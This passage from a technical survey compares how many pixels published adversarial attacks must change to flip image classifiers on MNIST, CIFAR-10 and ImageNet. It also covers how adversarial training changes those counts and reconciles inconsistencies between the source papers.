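| | same | Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack | 87.9% | median | 44 | 5.6% |
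| | same | JSMA | 99.6% | median | 46 | 5.9% |

Croce and Hein took the local-search figure in their comparison from the original paper because neither the code nor the models were available.

### The early targeted counts

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a demanding task, trying to turn each of 30,000 images into all nine other digits. This made 270,000 runs on LeNet, an early convolutional network. They stopped a run after changing 14.5% of the pixels, which in practice means 112 pixels because the attack changes them in pairs. Successful runs changed an average of 32 pixels. Including the failures raises the average to 4.44% of the image, or about 35 pixels.

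Some digits were much harder to produce than others, with 1 and 7 the hardest and 0, 8 and 9 the easiest. This is probably because this version of JSMA only brightens pixels. MNIST digits are white on black, so brightening adds strokes, and a 1 has fewer strokes than most digits. The version that darkens pixels changed fewer on average (3.62%, or about 28), but it succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 runs, so the lower average doesn't make it more efficient.

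The team also showed altered digits to people, who still read them correctly when the attack had changed fewer than 112 pixels (14.29%). A person would therefore correctly read a digit that the network misclassifies after 32 pixel changes.

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images and reached the chosen digit every time. Their average of 16 pixels is half of JSMA's 32, but the two figures come from different networks. When they ran two versions of JSMA on their own network, the versions needed 45 and 56 pixels for an average target. Part of the increase over 32 may come from the lack of a pixel limit. Papernot and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it needed more than 112 pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner let such runs continue and included them in the mean. For the hardest target, the two versions averaged 100 and 180 pixels.

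The mean of 8.5 pixels for the easiest target is the figure to compare with later untargeted counts. The median may well be lower. Carlini and Wagner also rounded every altered image to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file before counting it as a success. Their 2016 result is therefore close to the best medians of 2018 and 2019, as far as different networks can be compared.

### The later medians

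Schott and colleagues got their median of 9 pixels with the Pointwise attack, a decision-based method that scatters black and white specks over the digit until the label changes, then restores as many pixels as it can. An attack using only random specks changed a median of 44 pixels on the same network, so most of the specks in a successful random attack are unnecessary.

The comparison by Modas and colleagues lists 74 pixels for the "one-pixel attack" because it uses the extended version of Su and colleagues' attack, which adds a pixel after every failed run. Each pixel in a grey image takes three numbers, so with 74 pixels the search has to adjust 222 numbers at once, which is probably too many for a small evolving population to handle well.

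SparseFool's median of 13 on the same network suggests that most of the 74 pixels were unnecessary, although the samples differ. The team ran the one-pixel attack, which took about 310 seconds per image against SparseFool's 0.14, on only 100 images instead of all 10,000. In their JSMA test, they aimed at a random digit but stopped as soon as any wrong label appeared, so the pixel count should be lower than for a purely targeted attack.

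CornerSearch has the lowest median, 7 pixels. Croce and Hein ran it on the first 1,000 test images with a limit of 50 pixels, and it failed on fewer than 3% of the correctly classified ones, too few to move the median much. The Pointwise attack has a higher median but a slightly lower mean, 8.82 pixels compared with 9.21 for CornerSearch, possibly because it failed on nearly 8% of the images. The range from 7 to 46 pixels reflects differences between the attacks, since the network and the images stayed the same.

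### Networks trained or built to resist attacks

Adversarial training can lower the number of pixels needed to flip an MNIST image. The best-known defence in 2018, by Madry and colleagues, trains a network on images in which every pixel may shift by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. Schott and colleagues flipped half of the test images on this network with 4 pixels and all of them with 12. On their ordinary network, flipping half took 9 pixels.

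Croce and Hein found the same weakness in a network with this kind of training. CornerSearch flipped every correctly classified image in a sample of 500 by changing at most 15 pixels. A pixel attack can turn black into white, a change more than three times as large as any single shift in the training, so resistance to small shifts does not necessarily protect against it. Other kinds of adversarial training helped more. Croce and Hein trained one network against changes of limited Euclidean length and another against pixel attacks. At 15 pixels, the strongest of four attacks left 34.0% of the images correct on the first network and 39.8% on the second, compared with 3.6% on an ordinary network.

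The medians for protected networks run from 4 to 36 pixels:

| Source | Network | Median pixels | Share of image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues, 2018 | Madry and colleagues' network | 4 | 0.5% | 0% at 12 pixels |
| | convolutional network, black-and-white input | 11 | 1.4% | 38% at 12 pixels |
| | ABS | 22 | 2.8% | 78% at 12 pixels |
| | ABS, black-and-white input | 36 | 4.6% | 82% at 12 pixels |
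| Cinà and colleagues, 2025 | CNN-DDN | 16 | 2.0% | 16% at 24 pixels |
| | CNN-Trades | 9 | 1.1% | 2% at 24 pixels |

ABS (analysis by synthesis) is a model designed by Schott and colleagues. It learns to generate each of the ten digits, then labels a picture with the digit whose generator reproduces it best. Its counts are the highest in the table, but they come from only two attacks, random specks and Pointwise, and neither uses gradients. A stronger attack might flip the same images with far fewer pixels. The team acknowledged that better attacks might exist and planned to release the model for others to test.

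The newest counts come from σ-zero, an attack that Cinà and colleagues ran on the full test set against two networks trained to resist both small shifts and changes of limited Euclidean length. It flipped every image on both networks. The next-best attack, BB, changed a median of 18 pixels on each. SparseFool, which needed 13 on LeNet, changed 469 on one network and 463 on the other, more than half of each image.

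σ-zero's median of 16 is no step back from CornerSearch's 7, because the networks differ. Cinà and colleagues did not include a standard MNIST network in their comparison, so their results do not show how far σ-zero could lower the count there. CornerSearch's 7 is the lowest of the medians above for a standard network, and it dates from 2019.

### How often one pixel is enough

*AESOP* (2023), a study in *Applied Sciences*, counts how many images flip after a single pixel changes, which a median of 7 pixels doesn't show. It tries every possible one-pixel change on three accurate convolutional networks, setting each of the 784 pixels in each of the 10,000 test images to each of the 256 brightness values that an ordinary image file can store. This takes 200,704 trials per image and about two billion per network.

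One of the networks mislabels 0.22% of the unaltered images and has an error of 2.16% under a one-pixel attack. Across the three networks, the error under attack is 3 to 10 times the error on unaltered images. It isn't clear whether the 2.16% includes all the images that the network mislabels without an attack, so its robust accuracy at one pixel is between 97.6% and 97.8%.

The search covers every one-pixel change that an image file can store, so it also proves that the remaining images need at least two changed pixels on that network. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) looks for provably minimal changes of up to two pixels on 2,400 MNIST images.

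If changing one pixel flips an image's classification, changing a neighbouring pixel often does too. Testing only every second pixel in every second row, a quarter of the positions, would still find 94.53% of the vulnerable spots. *AESOP* attributes this clustering to the convolutional layers, which process neighbouring pixels together. The two outermost rings of the image contain 27% of its pixels but only 3.9% of the successful one-pixel attacks, as expected when the digit is in the middle.

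The exact brightness seldom matters. Testing one brightness value in five would find 99.02% of the attacks, because a pixel that flips the label usually does so over a wide range of values. The study suggests that an attack works once the brightness passes a threshold. If that holds in general, methods that try only black and white, such as CornerSearch, miss few successful attacks on MNIST.

In older work, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if changing it alone makes the network misclassify the image. They report that, on low-resolution image sets, a few random tries were often enough to find one. But their random method could push a pixel outside the valid range, so this result does not contradict the 2% that *AESOP* found with valid images.

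### Why MNIST is a special case

MNIST images have a single channel, so all the counts above use the same unit. The single channel also gives an attacker few options. CornerSearch starts with 1,568 single-pixel changes to a digit, one to black and one to white at each position. About half of them barely change the image, because most pixels are already nearly black or nearly white.

Nearly every MNIST pixel is close to black or white, so it can move by almost the full brightness range, while a mid-grey pixel can move by only half of it in either direction. Schott and colleagues used the near-binary values as a simple defence, rounding every pixel to black or white before their network classified the image. Rounding erases small shifts, so against an attacker who shifts all pixels slightly, the median shift needed rose from 0.08 to 0.34 of the brightness range. Against pixel attacks, the median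 rose only from 9 pixels to 11, because rounding doesn't undo a change from black to white.

MNIST networks are also unusually accurate. The one that Croce and Hein attacked classifies 99.66% of the 10,000 test images correctly, so the 34 it gets wrong before any pixels are changed cannot explain the low counts on MNIST.

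## How many pixels does it take on CIFAR-10?

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the strongest current attacks flip most images by changing 3 of the 1,024 pixels (0.29%), and nearly all of them by changing 10. The best-known result on this dataset is from the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues, which uses differential evolution. They published two sets of success rates. Changing one pixel succeeded for 63.5% to 71.7% of images in one set of test images, depending on the network, and for 22.6% to 35.2% in the other. The lower rates better indicate how often one pixel flips a correctly classified image.

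### One pixel on two test sets

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks: AllConv (the "all convolutional network"), Network in Network and VGG16. For their main experiment, they drew 500 random images per network from the 300,000-image CIFAR-10 test set on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They report that this set includes duplicates and images with rotation, clipping, blur or a few random bad pixels, and that nobody has released the exact procedure used to alter them. They considered the set more practical because real images also contain unknown noise.

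They kept images that the network had misclassified and treated the network's label for each unmodified image as correct. An attack therefore succeeded if it changed that label, even if the label had been wrong.

In a later experiment they went back to the original CIFAR-10 test set and attacked only images that the network classified correctly. They slightly changed the structure of two of the three networks and retrained all three to about the same accuracy as before. They then attacked 500 images per network with a search for any wrong label, and another 300 with a separate search for each of the nine wrong labels.

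| One-pixel attack | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack, first experiment | 85.6% | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| Kaggle images: success, any other label | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle images: success, one given label | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |
| Original images: success, any wrong label | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original images: success, one given label | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |

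The different search goal doesn't explain the gap. When the team calculated the original-set rates from the nine separate searches, as they had for the Kaggle images, they got 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, almost the same as with the direct search.

The misclassified images explain only part of the gap. VGG16 gets 16.7% of images wrong without an attack. Even if one pixel changed the label of every one of those, it would also have to flip at least 56% of the images that VGG16 classifies correctly to reach 63.53%. The same calculation gives at least 63% for AllConv and 68% for Network in Network. These minimums assume that the published accuracies hold for the 500 attacked images, but they are so far above 22.6% to 35.2% that most of the gap must have another source. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks are more accurate and more confident on the original pictures, which contain less noise.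 A blurred or rotated picture probably starts with a smaller margin, so one pixel can flip it more easily. The retraining may also have contributed.

The study's abstract gives the average of the three Kaggle rates, 67.97%, but for the original test set it notes only that the same vulnerability exists. This is probably why people so often quote the finding as "one pixel fools about two thirds of images". The corresponding average for the original test set is 29.7%, so the search found no successful one-pixel change for about seven in ten correctly classified images. One pixel may be enough for some of these, since Su and colleagues expected more generations or a larger population to raise their success rates.

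On the Kaggle images, successful attacks changed each colour channel of the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 145 of the 255 brightness levels, about half the full range. The attack needed 12,400 to 20,000 trials on average, or roughly 30 to 50 generations.

The networks also gave the new labels a higher average probability on the Kaggle images (68% to 79%) than on the original images (54% to 60%). This is at least partly because the search on the Kaggle images continued until the new label's probability passed 90%, while the search on the original images stopped once the new label became more probable than the correct one.

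Some wrong labels were much easier to reach than others. Changing one pixel often made a network label a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as an automobile. For most pairs of classes, the attack worked about equally well in both directions, though on the original images it turned ships into airplanes far more often than airplanes into ships. A Kaggle image could reach an average of 1.5 to 2.1 other labels, depending on the network. For the original images, the rates in the table imply an average of only 0.3 to 0.5. One picture of a dog could reach all nine other labels, each through a change to a single pixel.

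### Three and five pixels in the same study

Su and colleagues also let their attack change more pixels in the Kaggle images. With three pixels, it changed AllConv's label for 86.53% of the images, up from 68.71% with one. The success rate for changing an image's label to a chosen one doubled, from 19.82% to 40.57%.

Five-pixel attacks succeeded 86.34% of the time when any label change counted and 44.00% when the attack had to produce a given label. The first rate is slightly below the 86.53% for three pixels, even though a five-pixel attack can make any three-pixel change. The study's text says both runs attacked AllConv, but the caption of its results table says the five-pixel run attacked Network in Network. If so, the two rates don't measure the effect of two extra pixels. Otherwise, the search must have missed a few images that it could flip with three pixels, perhaps because it had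 25 numbers to adjust instead of 15. The study tested only one-pixel changes on the original test set, so it has no three-pixel or five-pixel rate for correctly classified images alone.

Two years later, the same team tested five-pixel changes again in *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019), and reported success rates of 61.3% to 72.3% on the same three types of network. These rates are lower than the earlier 86%, probably because the new search also penalised large changes. It changed each channel of a modified pixel by an average of 14 to 23 levels, compared with more than 120 in the one-pixel study.

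### Other early counts

Before the one-pixel study, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan used local search to change about 31 to 38 pixels per CIFAR-10 image. SparseFool later reduced this to a median of 11 on one network, VGG-19, according to Modas's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022). The thesis also reports much lower counts for the extended one-pixel attack.

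| Source | Network (accuracy) | Attack | Success rate | Statistic | Pixels | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016 | Network in Network (83.5%) | local search | 97.5% | mean | 33 | 3.24% |
| | VGG (80.2%) | same | 97.5% | mean | 31 | 2.99% |
| | Network in Network, batch normalisation (88.4%) | same | 97.3% | mean | 38 | 3.75% |
| | VGG, batch normalisation (88.4%) | same | 97.2% | mean | 32 | 3.16% |
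| Modas, 2022 | VGG-19 (92.71%) | SparseFool | 100% | median | 11 | 1.07% |
| | same | JSMA, random target | 98.12% | median | 23 | 2.25% |
| | same | extended one-pixel attack | 100% | median | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| | ResNet-18 (92.74%) | SparseFool | 100% | median | 13 | 1.27% |
| | same | JSMA, random target | 100% | median | 40 | 3.91% |
| | same | extended one-pixel attack | 100% | median | 2 | 0.2% |

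Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan published error rates after the attack, such as 97.89% for Network in Network without batch normalisation (a step that rescales the values inside a network). That figure includes the 16.54% of images that the network misclassified before the attack. The success rates in the table exclude those images, so they are slightly lower than the published error rates.

Two features of the local search probably inflated its counts. It changed five pixels in every round, so it could easily change more than it needed. It also multiplied each colour value by 1.5 instead of pushing it to an extreme, and because the scale runs from negative to positive, values near zero hardly changed. The team also tried the harder task of pushing the correct label out of the top four guesses on Network in Network. This took an average of 7.27% of the pixels, or about 74, and the network's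 top-four error after the attack was 60%.

The medians in Modas's thesis are the numbers of pixels needed to change the network's original answer, as in the Kaggle experiment, so they include some images that the network had already misclassified. The networks were about 93% accurate, so this should matter little. A bigger limitation is that Modas ran the one-pixel attack on only 100 images. The median of 1.5 on VGG-19 means that half of those images flipped with one pixel and the other half needed at least two.

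Even so, the attack's medians of 1.5 and 2 are far below SparseFool's 11 and 13. Modas attributes the difference to SparseFool's use of the ℓ1 norm, which often fails to find the smallest number of pixels. But SparseFool is much faster, taking 0.34 seconds per image on VGG-19, compared with 103 for the one-pixel attack.

The same two attacks ranked in the opposite order on MNIST, probably because many CIFAR-10 images flip after one or two pixels change, so the evolutionary search never reaches the large sets of pixels that it handles badly. SparseFool's 11 pixels were thus well above the number needed to flip the network's prediction.

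### The present count for a standard network

The most recent counts come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the 2026 preprint that introduced GRS. Its standard model is a PreAct ResNet-18, a version of a common 18-layer network, trained on ordinary images. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps, on 2,000 test images at budgets of 5 and 10 pixels and on 1,000 at budgets of 3 and 8.

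| Pixel budget k | Share of image | Robust accuracy under sAA | Robust accuracy under sAA and GRS together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29% | 20.6% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 0.49% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 0.78% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.98% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last column counts an image as flipped if either sAA or GRS flipped it. At 3 and 8 pixels, the experiment used a GRS variant with slightly different settings. Adding GRS lowers the curve by at most 1.5 points, and with ten pixels only about two images in 2,000 keep their correct label.

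The 79.4% of images misclassified after three pixels are changed include those the model already got wrong. The model must classify at least 61.1% of unmodified images correctly, since that many stayed correct under GreedyPixel, a much weaker attack, with a budget of five pixels. At that minimum accuracy, changing three pixels would flip (61.1 − 20.6)/61.1, or 66%, of the correctly classified images. The share is probably higher, since an ordinary ResNet-18 is usually far more accurate. At the 92.74% accuracy of the ResNet-18 in Modas's thesis, it would be 78%.

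Changing three of the 1,024 pixels therefore flips more than half of the images that the model classifies correctly. Sampling error is too small to explain this result, since it is about 2.5 points either way on 1,000 images, and robust accuracy would have to be at least 10 points higher to bring the share down to half.

The median count for this model is therefore at most 3 pixels, whether or not images it already misclassifies count as zeros. A median of 1 is unlikely, because changing one pixel flipped at most 35.2% of correctly classified images in Su and colleagues' tests, though their networks were older and their search may have missed some images that one pixel could flip. Together with Modas's median of 2 on a similar network, this suggests a median of 2 or 3.

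### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training raises the count on CIFAR-10. The preprint has full curves for three robustly trained 18-layer networks. Gowal and colleagues trained one of them on images in which every feature may shift by a small amount (ℓ∞ training). Sehwag and colleagues trained another against changes of limited Euclidean length (ℓ2 training). The remaining network, sAT, comes from Zhong and colleagues, who trained it against their own pixel attack, Sparse-PGD, with a budget of 120 pixels. These are the shares of all test images that each network still classifies correctly after sAA:

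| Pixel budget k | Standard | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained | Trained against sparse attacks (sAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 44.3% | 59.7% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23.6% | 31.3% | 59.2% |
| 15 | not tested | 10.8% | 13.2% | 47.2% |
| 20 | not tested | 6.3% | 4.7% | 35.2% |
| 30 | not tested | 0.7% | 0.0% | 19.5% |

The standard network falls to about 20% robust accuracy at 3 pixels. The ℓ∞-trained and ℓ2-trained networks reach that level between 10 and 15 pixels, and sAT at about 30, which is still only 2.9% of the image. By this measure, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 adversarial training multiply the number of pixels needed by three to five, and training against sparse attacks multiplies it by about ten.

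The medians show a similar rise. If images the network already misclassifies count as zero pixels, the median is at most 5 pixels for the ℓ∞-trained network, 6 to 10 for the ℓ2-trained one and 11 to 15 for sAT. Excluding those images could only raise these figures. On MNIST, by contrast, training against small shifts was associated with a lower count.

The ℓ2-trained network is clearly more robust than the ℓ∞-trained one at 5 pixels, but the two are about equally robust by 20 pixels, where 3.8% of the images remain correctly classified under both sAA and GRS on the ℓ∞-trained network and 3.9% on the ℓ2-trained one.

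Tests on more networks don't settle which of these two kinds of training resists pixel attacks better. The preprint covers nine such models from RobustBench, a public collection of robustly trained classifiers. Changing 20 pixels with sAA flips most images on all nine, leaving between 4.7% and 13.7% correct. Two teams each contributed an ℓ∞-trained and an ℓ2-trained model with the same architecture. Sehwag and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network does better than their ℓ2-trained one (7.6% correct against 4.7%), but the order reverses for Wang and colleagues' larger networks (5.2% against 9.0%).

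The most resistant network in the preprint is sTRADES, which Zhong and colleagues also trained against Sparse-PGD, but with a different training objective called TRADES. With a budget of 20 pixels, sAA leaves 61.3% of the images correctly classified, and the figure falls to 56.3% when images that only GRS flipped are also counted as flipped. The network's accuracy on unmodified images is at least 85.8%, because σ-zero left that many correct at the same budget. Twenty pixels therefore flip between 34% and 44% of the images it classifies correctly, so its median is above 20 for these attacks. It is the only CIFAR-10 network in the preprint on which 20 pixels flip fewer than half of the images.

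### Medians in features

Cinà and colleagues measured medians directly with σ-zero, using the full CIFAR-10 test set, but they counted features. The medians and success rates below, for three robustly trained networks, include already misclassified images as zeros:

| Training of the network | Median features | Share of features | Pixels that this many features can touch | Success within 24 features | Success within 50 features |
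|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (small shifts) | 11 | 0.36% | 4 to 11 | 76.5% | 95.4% |
| ℓ2 (limited Euclidean length) | 15 | 0.49% | 5 to 15 | 74.6% | 97.6% |
| ℓ1 (limited total change) | 32 | 1.04% | 11 to 32 | 38.6% | 73.0% |

σ-zero eventually found a wrong label for every image on all three networks. The next-best medians came from the BB attack when it started from an image of another class, and were 16, 17 and 34 features.

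The 11 features for the ℓ∞-trained network are consistent with the median of at most 5 pixels for Gowal and colleagues' network, because the models differ and 11 features can lie in as few as four pixels.

The ℓ2-trained network again does better than the ℓ∞-trained network only at small budgets. Its median is higher, and its predictions flip on slightly fewer images when up to 24 features can change, but on about two percentage points more when up to 50 can change.

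## How many pixels does it take on ImageNet?

On an ordinary ImageNet network, the strongest current attacks flip about three in four correctly classified images by changing 20 of the 50,176 pixels (0.04%), and nearly all of them by changing 50. The earliest counts were much higher. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's 2016 local search changed just under 0.55% of the pixels on average, or about 275 in a 224×224 image. The search stopped at 750 pixels (1.5%). Such a limit tends to lower the average, because the images that need the most pixels count as failures.

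Two years later, Modas and colleagues ran SparseFool on DenseNet-161, where it changed a median of 0.29% of an image's pixels, or about 145. That is probably well above the minimum, just as SparseFool's counts on CIFAR-10 were.

### One pixel on AlexNet

Su and colleagues also tried their one-pixel attack against AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, using ImageNet pictures. They resized the pictures to 227×227, which makes one pixel 0.0019% of the image. The reported success rate is 16.04% in the final version of the study and 41.22% in an earlier version.

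| | Earlier version | Version of May 2019 | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 600 | 150 | 105 |
| Source of the images | validation set | test set | test set |
| Success rate | 41.22% | 16.04% | 16.04% |
| Average probability of the new label | 5.5% | 22.9% | 22.9% |

The two later versions both report a success rate of 16.04%, but one gives the number of images as 105 and the other as 150, and neither number can produce exactly that rate. Seventeen successes out of 105 would be 16.19%, and 24 out of 150 would be 16.00%. Seventeen out of 106 is 16.04%, so the team probably attacked 106 images. With a sample that small, the attack's true success rate on AlexNet could be anywhere from about 10% to 24%.

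The fall from 41% to 16% is about six times the standard error of the difference, so chance can't explain it. The images came from a different collection, and the May 2019 version describes two preparation steps that the earlier one doesn't mention. The team converted the JPEG files to PNG, a lossless format, and resized them with a nearest-neighbour filter, which copies existing pixels instead of blending them. Su and colleagues warn that preparing the images differently can affect both AlexNet's accuracy and the attack's success rate, but they don't say that this caused the fall. The text of the May 2019 version still discusses the old average probability of 5.53%, although its table gives 22.91%, so the team evidently replaced the results without fully updating the text.

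The earlier rate may also include images that AlexNet had already misclassified. AlexNet gets 42.7% of unmodified images wrong, close to the 41.22% success rate. The earlier version measured success by comparing the score of the true class with the highest other score. If "true" meant the official label and the sample included AlexNet's mistakes, those mistakes could account for the whole 41%. Whether this happened isn't clear from the description of the experiment, but the possibility is a good reason not to quote the older figure.

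The newer figure probably understates how many images one pixel can flip. To save time, the team kept the search settings from CIFAR-10, which allow at most 40,400 trials. A 227×227 image has 51,529 pixels, so the search could not have tried every pixel in even one colour. It also aimed only to lower the correct label's probability, rather than to raise another label's probability above it. A successful attack took 25,600 trials on average, compared with 12,400 to 20,000 on the CIFAR-10 networks.

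### Twenty, fifty and a hundred pixels

The most recent counts come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which tests five networks on 1,000 validation images at 224×224 pixels. One is a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. The other four are ℓ∞-trained: a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues, another ResNet-50 from Wong and colleagues, and an XCiT-S12 from Debenedetti and colleagues. XCiT is a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image more directly than a convolutional network does.

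These are the shares of all test images that each network still classifies correctly after sAA, the standard ensemble of three attacks. The figures in brackets are the shares still classified correctly after both sAA and GRS, the preprint's own attack.

| Network | 20 pixels (0.04%) | 50 pixels (0.10%) | 100 pixels (0.20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 17.6% (15.0%) | 2.6% (2.0%) | 0.3% (0.3%) |
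| Salman ResNet-18, ℓ∞-trained | 11.4% (9.5%) | 4.2% (3.2%) | 1.3% (0.4%) |
| Salman ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | 19.1% (16.9%) | 7.6% (6.1%) | 3.7% (2.3%) |
| Wong ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | 16.9% (14.8%) | 7.6% (6.1%) | 4.6% (2.9%) |
| XCiT-S12, ℓ∞-trained | 46.1% (42.9%) | 28.4% (23.4%) | 14.7% (11.7%) |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet validation images correctly. If that holds for these 1,000 images, changing 20 pixels flips about 77% of the ones it gets right, and changing 50 flips about 97%. Its accuracy on the unmodified images must be at least 48.2%, because it still classified that share correctly under a weaker attack. Even at that minimum, 20 pixels would flip 63% of the correctly classified images, so the median count for those images is at most 20 pixels. The changes are hard to see at this scale, and the preprint's illustrations enlarge each changed pixel to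 a 7×7 block.

Adversarial training helps the ResNets very little at 20 pixels. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training multiplied the number of pixels needed by three to five, but on ImageNet the three ℓ∞-trained ResNets still classify only 11.4% to 19.1% of the images correctly, about the same as the standard network. Their lower initial accuracy hides some of the benefit. Cinà and colleagues list an accuracy of 55.62% for Wong's network, so 20 pixels flip about 70% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 77% for the standard ResNet-50. The benefit is clearer at 100 pixels, where Wong's network still gets about 8% of its initially correct images right, compared with 0.4% for the standard network.

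XCiT is much harder to flip. Given its listed accuracy of 72.34%, changing 20 pixels flips about 36% of the images it classifies correctly, changing 50 flips 61% and changing 100 flips 80%. With these attacks, the median number of pixels needed to flip a correctly classified image is between 21 and 50.

The preprint's results don't show that the transformer design alone explains this. On CIFAR-10, changing 20 pixels leaves an XCiT-S12 correct on 8.9% of images, only slightly more than the 5.2% to 7.6% for the other ℓ∞-trained networks. The preprint also doesn't test an XCiT trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which would be needed to separate the effects of design and training.

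The results for XCiT also depend more on the choice of attack. These are the shares still correct when each attack that uses gradients works alone with a budget of 50 pixels:

| Network | Sparse-PGD (better version) | GRS | σ-zero | PGD₀ | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 48.2% | 42.2% |
| Salman ResNet-18 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 26.7% | 19.0% |
| Salman ResNet-50 | 10.5% | 7.7% | 8.1% | 36.6% | 34.1% |
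| Wong ResNet-50 | 10.6% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| XCiT-S12 | 30.5% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 55.1% | 58.6% |

Sparse-PGD, GRS and σ-zero agree to within four percentage points on every ResNet but differ by nearly eleven on XCiT. Adding GRS to the ensemble also lowers XCiT's robust accuracy at 50 pixels by five points, the largest drop in the earlier table, so the XCiT counts are the most likely to fall as attacks improve. The choice of random start matters much less. Three runs of GRS with different random starts averaged 26.5% on XCiT with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the spread was at most 0.5 points on the ResNets.

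PGD₀ and GreedyPixel are far behind on all five networks. Relying on PGD₀ alone would overstate the number of pixels needed. With 50 pixels, it brings the standard ResNet-50's accuracy just below one half, while a stronger attack brings it below one fifth with 20.

Some of GRS's strength comes from settings chosen on ImageNet. Its designers compared nine variants on 500 other validation images and kept the best. At 20 pixels, this raised the share of test images flipped by 3.5 to 5.7 percentage points over an earlier version of GRS on the three ℓ∞-trained ResNets, but brought no improvement on the standard ResNet-50.

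### Why a robust network can have the lower median

Cinà and colleagues used σ-zero to measure the median number of changes needed on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, counting features instead of pixels. The median was 5 features for a standard ResNet-18 but only 3 for a ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues trained to resist attacks. Adversarial training seems to have made the network easier to flip, the opposite of what it is meant to do.

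This is because the medians include images that the network already misclassifies, which count as needing zero pixel changes. Cinà and colleagues list an accuracy of 76.52% for the standard network and 62.56% for the adversarially trained one. Out of 1,000 images, the standard network already gets about 235 wrong, so the attack has to flip another 265 to reach the median, the easiest 35% of the 765 it classifies correctly. The adversarially trained network starts with 374 mistakes, so the attack has to flip only 126 images, the easiest 20% of 626.

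In general, if a network misclassifies a share e of the images, the median over all images falls at this position among the correctly classified ones, ordered from easiest to hardest to flip:

(0.5 − e) / (1 − e)

The medians of 5 and 3 thus describe images at different points in the order. A fairer comparison removes the mistakes from the success rates:

| Network | Accuracy | Median features | Wrong after 24 features, all images | Flipped by 24 features, correct images only | Flipped by 50 features, correct images only |
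|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 76.52% | 5 | 82.6% | 77% | 95% |
| Engstrom ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 3 | 76.9% | 63% | 80% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' network | 76.86% | 13 | 66.7% | 57% | 83% |
| XCiT-S12 | 72.34% | 23 | 50.7% | 32% | 52% |

The last two columns are approximate because the accuracies come from a public benchmark and may differ slightly on the 1,000 attacked images. Even so, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 does clearly better than the standard network at 24 and 50 features. At 3 features, the published figures don't show which network is more robust on correctly classified images.

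The 76.52% accuracy looks too high for a ResNet-18, which usually classifies about 70% of ImageNet images correctly. It may belong to a ResNet-50. The explanation holds either way. At 70% accuracy, the standard network's median would mark off the 29% of its correctly classified images that are easiest to flip, still well above 20%. Changing 24 features would flip 75% of all its correctly classified images instead of 77%.

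Other attacks show the same reversal as σ-zero. The BB attack, starting from an image of another class, has a median of 7 features on the standard network and 4 on the adversarially trained one. The medians are 12 and 9 for FMN, and 14 and 12 for VFGA. A difference of two features is also no larger than the effect of σ-zero's settings. When Cinà and colleagues varied two of them on the standard ResNet-18, the median ranged from 5 to 7.

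Five features lie in at most five pixels, so changing at most 0.01% of the picture is enough to leave the standard ResNet-18 wrong on half of all images, including those it misclassified from the start. The median for correctly classified images alone is higher, between 5 and 24 features.

XCiT is again the hardest network to flip, and half of its correctly classified images need about 50 features or more. The 2026 preprint attacks the same network, and its results are consistent with these. σ-zero leaves 49.3% of the images correct with a budget of 24 features and 34.9% with 50. The preprint's ensemble leaves 46.1% correct with 20 pixels and 28.4% with 50. The pixel budgets should leave fewer images correct, since 20 pixels contain 60 features.

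### Attacks that see only the scores

An attacker without gradients can do nearly as well on ResNets when the pixel budget is small. The preprint gives separate results for Sparse-RS, a random search that uses only the class scores and makes 10,000 queries per image. The figures in brackets are for the better version of Sparse-PGD, which uses the gradient and three times as much computation.

| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
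|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 20.0% (23.9%) | 5.3% (3.7%) | 1.7% (0.3%) |
| Salman ResNet-18 | 12.7% (14.4%) | 6.5% (5.3%) | 4.1% (1.3%) |
| Salman ResNet-50 | 19.8% (27.2%) | 9.5% (10.5%) | 5.7% (4.5%) |
| Wong ResNet-50 | 17.9% (21.4%) | 9.3% (10.6%) | 6.8% (4.8%) |
| XCiT-S12 | 51.2% (48.0%) | 40.3% (30.5%) | 34.0% (15.8%) |

Sparse-RS flips more images than Sparse-PGD on all four ResNets when the attacks can change 20 pixels, but Sparse-PGD flips more on all four when they can change 100. Croce and colleagues found that Sparse-RS beat every white-box attack they tried on ImageNet, but that was before Sparse-PGD existed.

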